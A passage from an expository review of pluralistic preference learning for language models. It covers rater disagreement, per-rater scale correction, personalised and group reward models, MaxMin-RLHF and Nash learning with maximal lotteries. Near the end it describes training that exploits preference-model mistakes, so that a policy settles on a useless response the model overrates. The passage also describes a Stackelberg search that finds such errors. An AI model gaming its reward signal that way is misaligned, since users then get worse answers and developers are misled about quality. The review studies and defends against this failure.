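How much disagreement a dataset contains also depends on which responses people see, because raters who choose among similar answers can't show that they want different things. Zhang and colleagues curated sets of responses to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason, and used them to survey 15,000 people in the same five countries. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's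 preferences. A set of four answers sampled in the usual way contained one with traditional values only 15% of the time.

Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then had a language model choose responses according to a given value and fine-tuned other models on its choices. The fine-tuned models barely moved towards that value when the choices came from ordinary sets of responses, but they beat the original models 70% to 90% of the time when the choices came from the varied sets. No people took part in this experiment, so it is evidence of what such data can teach a model, but not much evidence of how many people hold each value.

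### Careless answers and real disagreement

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes from a misread or badly designed task. Personal rewards make sense only for genuine preferences. In the other cases, developers should drop the answer or ask a better question.

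Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice, to see how common such answers are. In 136 of 683 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those, the exchange was identical. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, including an even-handed answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored at 87 and later at 54. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44, but those 44 were selected for being inconsistent, so this doesn't imply that most ratings are non-attitudes. In four fifths of the 683 cases, the scores differed by less than 15 points.

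Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of how harmful prompts are. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters. The difference could also arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency could therefore remove people with moderate views along with careless ones.

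Repeating a question also doesn't reveal when raters understand it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply her meaning consistently. A clearer question might remove their disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that raters can also appear to disagree when they have to pick one of several acceptable responses to a prompt.

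### Correcting each rater's scale

Two people with the same preferences can still give very different scores, because one uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 and the other stays between 60 and 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training an ordinary reward model r on pooled comparisons. The method assumes that rater j scores response x at

αⱼ · r(x) + βⱼ + random error

The slope αⱼ is the number of points she adds for one unit of reward, and the offset βⱼ is her score for a response with a reward of zero. A simple regression on her past scores estimates both, but badly if she has given only a few. Raj therefore moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. Her own estimate gets a weight of

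τ² / (τ² + V)

and the average gets the rest. Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters (unrelated to the τ of the training penalty), and V is the variance of the error in her estimate. Suppose τ² and V are both 4, her estimated slope is 10 and the average is 6. The weight is then 1/2 and the corrected slope is 8. With four times as many scores from her, V falls to 1 and the corrected slope is 9.2.

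On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points with one scale for everyone to 23.3. The method needs about five scores from each person, and with three it does worse than the common scale. Predictions became less accurate for 28% of raters. In a different test that grouped quality scores by prompt instead of by rater, the method more than doubled the error with two of four base models.

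The gain is much smaller for comparisons. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error on PRISM by 7.5%, but an offset cancels when one person compares two responses. A positive slope doesn't change which response gets the higher score either. The corrected model therefore predicted 68.3% of choices correctly, the same as before. On MultiPref, where people chose from five grades of preference instead of giving scores, the error fell by only 0.5%.

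The method can't represent people who rank responses differently, because it gives everyone the ranking in r. Averaging the corrected scores over any group of raters gives a positive multiple of r plus a constant, so a developer who trained one shared model would still be using the pooled ranking.

### A reward for each person

Fitting a separate reward model to every rater would preserve their rankings, but nobody answers enough questions for that. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed sharing most of the work. One function ψ, the same for everyone, turns each response into a short list of numbers. Rater i has her own list of weights θᵢ, and her reward is

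rᵢ(x) = θᵢ · ψ(x)

The method fits ψ and all the weights together to make everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible. Everyone's answers help determine ψ, so each person needs to answer only enough questions to determine a few weights. Park and colleagues prove that this saves data if raters' weights vary in enough directions. When raters answer too few questions to determine even those weights, Park and colleagues sort them into types and fit one reward to each type.

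In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version on real raters. Each person's reward is a weighted average of a small number of component rewards, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The components are linear functions of the embedding from an existing reward model. For a new person, the components stay fixed and only the weights are fitted.

The number of components limits which differences the method can represent. Two components can't produce the rankings of the three groups in the opening example. As weight moves from one component to the other, the gap in reward between two responses changes at a constant rate, so each pair of responses can change order only once. Whichever group's weight lies between the other two, some pair would have to change order twice to produce all three rankings. Three components are enough, since each group can have its own.

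The table shows how often each method predicted which response a person preferred.

| Data | Pooled reward | Personal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, about 4 comparisons per person | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per known rater | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per known rater | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 86.4% | 93.8% |
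| Simulated users with similar tastes | 93.2% | 96.0% |

The gain of 8.5 points from about four comparisons per person may not come from taste alone. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Bose and colleagues fitted and tested each person's weights on her own conversations, so the weights could reflect what she talks about as well as what she likes. Since no two participants rated the same conversation, the data can't separate these effects. On the Reddit summaries, the gain halves when each known rater supplies 150 comparisons instead of 100, so part of it may come from making better use of a small sample.

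Keeping raters' identities doesn't guarantee an improvement. For people who were not in the PRISM training data, two earlier personalised methods predicted 58.2% and 59.0% of choices correctly, while the pooled reward predicted 61.0%. Later work has tried other ways to separate what raters share from what is personal. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives the reward model one matrix for everyone and a small matrix for each user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the starting weights so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt them to a new user. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual preferences, the best existing models reach only 75.9%, according to Raj.

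Personal rewards are enough if a chatbot can give each user a different answer. If everyone must get the same behaviour, someone still has to decide how to combine the rewards. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining them is neutral between values. Personal rewards can reproduce the rankings of all five raters from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, but adding up their Borda scores selects b, while counting their first choices selects a.

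*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes this decision explicit. The system fits personal rewards as *LoRe* does and picks some of them as a jury. Each member ranks a set of candidate responses, and a voting rule selects the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. Freedman chose it because adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the outcome. The jury can also be updated over time, since adding new people requires only new weights. In tests with simulated raters, whose moral values were meant to resemble those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the jury's members and the voting rule could change the winning response substantially.

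A developer could instead add up the personal rewards, as Harsanyi's theorem recommends, but would then have to choose a weight for each person. Either way, raters who know the rule may have a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues design a scheme in which raters report how much they like each answer and bear a cost that depends on their reports, so that honesty is their best strategy. They prove this by assuming that raters weigh the cost against the result in a particular way, but they don't test the scheme on real raters.

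### A reward for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a separate reward to each group of raters, then train a single policy to do as well as possible for the group that fares worst. They begin by proving a limit on how well one pooled reward can serve a group.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two groups and one pair of responses. Suppose a group that makes up a share η of raters picks x over y with probability p, and everyone else picks x with probability p′. Then

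pooled win rate − p = (1 − η)(p′ − p)

The pooled rate is therefore furthest from a group's own rate when the group is small and its preferences are unusual. If a fifth of raters pick x 10% of the time and the others pick it 90% of the time, x wins 74% of comparisons. A reward fitted to all the raters puts x ahead by 1.05, but one fitted only to the minority would put it behind by 2.20.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to many responses, with rewards that are linear in a response's features. Let ε measure how much more a group's preferences differ from those of some comparison group than any other group's do, and let D be an upper bound on the size of the features. The weights in the pooled reward then differ from the group's own weights by at least

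ε(1 − η) / 4D

They also derive a lower bound on what the group loses after training, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. In the theorem, this bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), but the steps in their proof outline give the square of that quantity, which is a weaker bound. The comparison is also demanding, because if two groups have different ideal policies, no shared policy can be ideal for both, however many reward functions the developer fits. The loss therefore comes partly from using one policy for all groups, which the MaxMin method also does.

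For this method, the data must show which answers came from the same person, but need not show which group she belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a rough reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the group whose reward model makes her answers most probable, refits each model to its group's answers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the policy to raise that group's reward.

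In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, following different instructions for each. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

The gain from the full method is harder to judge. It seems to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with a pooled model trained on equal groups. The MaxMin policy beat the starting model more often than the pooled model did in all six groups tested, by 1 to 8 percentage points. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points, and GPT-4 was also the judge. The algorithm sorted every rater correctly after four rounds, but the experimenters had made the groups distinct and specified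 how many there were, and real raters may not fall into clear groups.

Identifying the worst-off group is a deeper problem because, as the previous section noted, adding a constant to a group's utilities can change which group is worst off, and comparisons cannot reveal that constant. In the 70/30 example, if each group values its less preferred response at zero and we ignore the penalty for leaving the starting policy, the MaxMin policy writes A 80% of the time, which gives each group an average utility of 0.8. If we add 1 to both of the minority's utilities, the minority can no longer be worse off than the majority, so the MaxMin policy always writes A. A policy that maximises average utility would always write B, with or without the added constant.

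Someone therefore has to decide what level of utility counts as equally bad for each group. The rule also takes no account of group size, so 1% of raters can influence the policy as much as the other 99%. Some people will see that as protecting minorities and others as unfair to everyone else, and preference data can't settle who is right.

### Training without a reward function

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often raters prefer one response to the other. Training it doesn't require knowing who made each comparison. The prediction doesn't have to come from a difference between two rewards, so the model can represent a Condorcet cycle exactly.

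Since responses no longer have scores, training takes the form of a game. One policy writes x, a rival policy writes y, and the preference model supplies p(x, y), the chance that x wins. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) sets it out, the aim is to find the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of the average of p(x, y)

where x comes from π and y from π′. Either player could copy the other and win half the time, which is why no rival can beat the solution on average.

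Halpern and colleagues note that with one prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for leaving the starting policy, the solution is a maximal lottery. This voting rule gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response gets a probability of 1. The rule therefore selects a for the five raters, while the standard reward fit selects b.

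For the three groups in the opening example, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* trained a language model on the same kind of cycle among three colours, and the model learned to name each colour about 33% of the time. When the majorities differ in size, the probabilities can be unequal. Suppose a beats b in 70% of comparisons, b beats c in 60% and c beats a in 60%. The maximal lottery then gives a and b a probability of 25% each and c a probability of 50%. This lottery ties with a on average, because it draws c twice as often as b, but c's margin over a (20 points) is half of a's margin over b (40 points).

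Nash learning avoids several of the standard fit's problems. Near-copies of a response share its probability and don't affect the other responses. If developers add a second version of c to the three groups' choices, a and b keep a third each and the two versions of c split the remaining third. How often each pair appears in the data doesn't matter, as long as the preference model has learned the win rates correctly.

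The method responds to how many raters prefer a response but hardly at all to how strongly they prefer it, although its worst-case loss of average utility is smaller than that of reward-based training. When 51% of raters prefer x to y, the policy always writes x. When the policy mixes responses, it chooses among them at random, which gives the three groups no more utility on average than a single fixed response would.

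A representative agent can also reappear in how the predicted win rate is interpreted. The natural interpretation is the share of raters who prefer x. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) instead recommends treating the win rate as the degree of belief of a single decision-maker who is unsure which response is better.

A preference model also has more to learn than a reward model. For ten responses to one prompt, a reward model needs to estimate only nine reward differences, which determine all 45 pairwise win rates. In a preference model, each of the 45 can take its own value. A network can generalise from some pairs to others, but it may be wrong about pairs unlike those that raters judged.

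Training can exploit such mistakes. Suppose a preference model wrongly predicts that a useless response d beats each of a, b and c in 51% of comparisons. The policy will then always write d in the unpenalised game. Reward-based training has the same weakness if the reward model overrates d. Formenti and colleagues point out that preference data cover only a small part of the possible responses, and that training favours responses outside that part that the preference model overvalues.

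They propose using this tendency to find the mistakes. They train several preference models on the same data and treat disagreement between the models' predictions as a sign of error. One policy, the leader, writes a response on which the models should agree. Another, the follower, is given that response and writes an alternative meant to make the models disagree as much as possible. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The resulting pairs of responses are candidates for new human judgements.

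In small experiments with an artificial judge in place of people, the trained policies found more comparisons on which the preference models disagreed strongly and also reversed the judge's preference. The search can miss errors that all the models share. For example, if raters with a particular taste are missing from the data, every model may confidently predict the same wrong answer for them.
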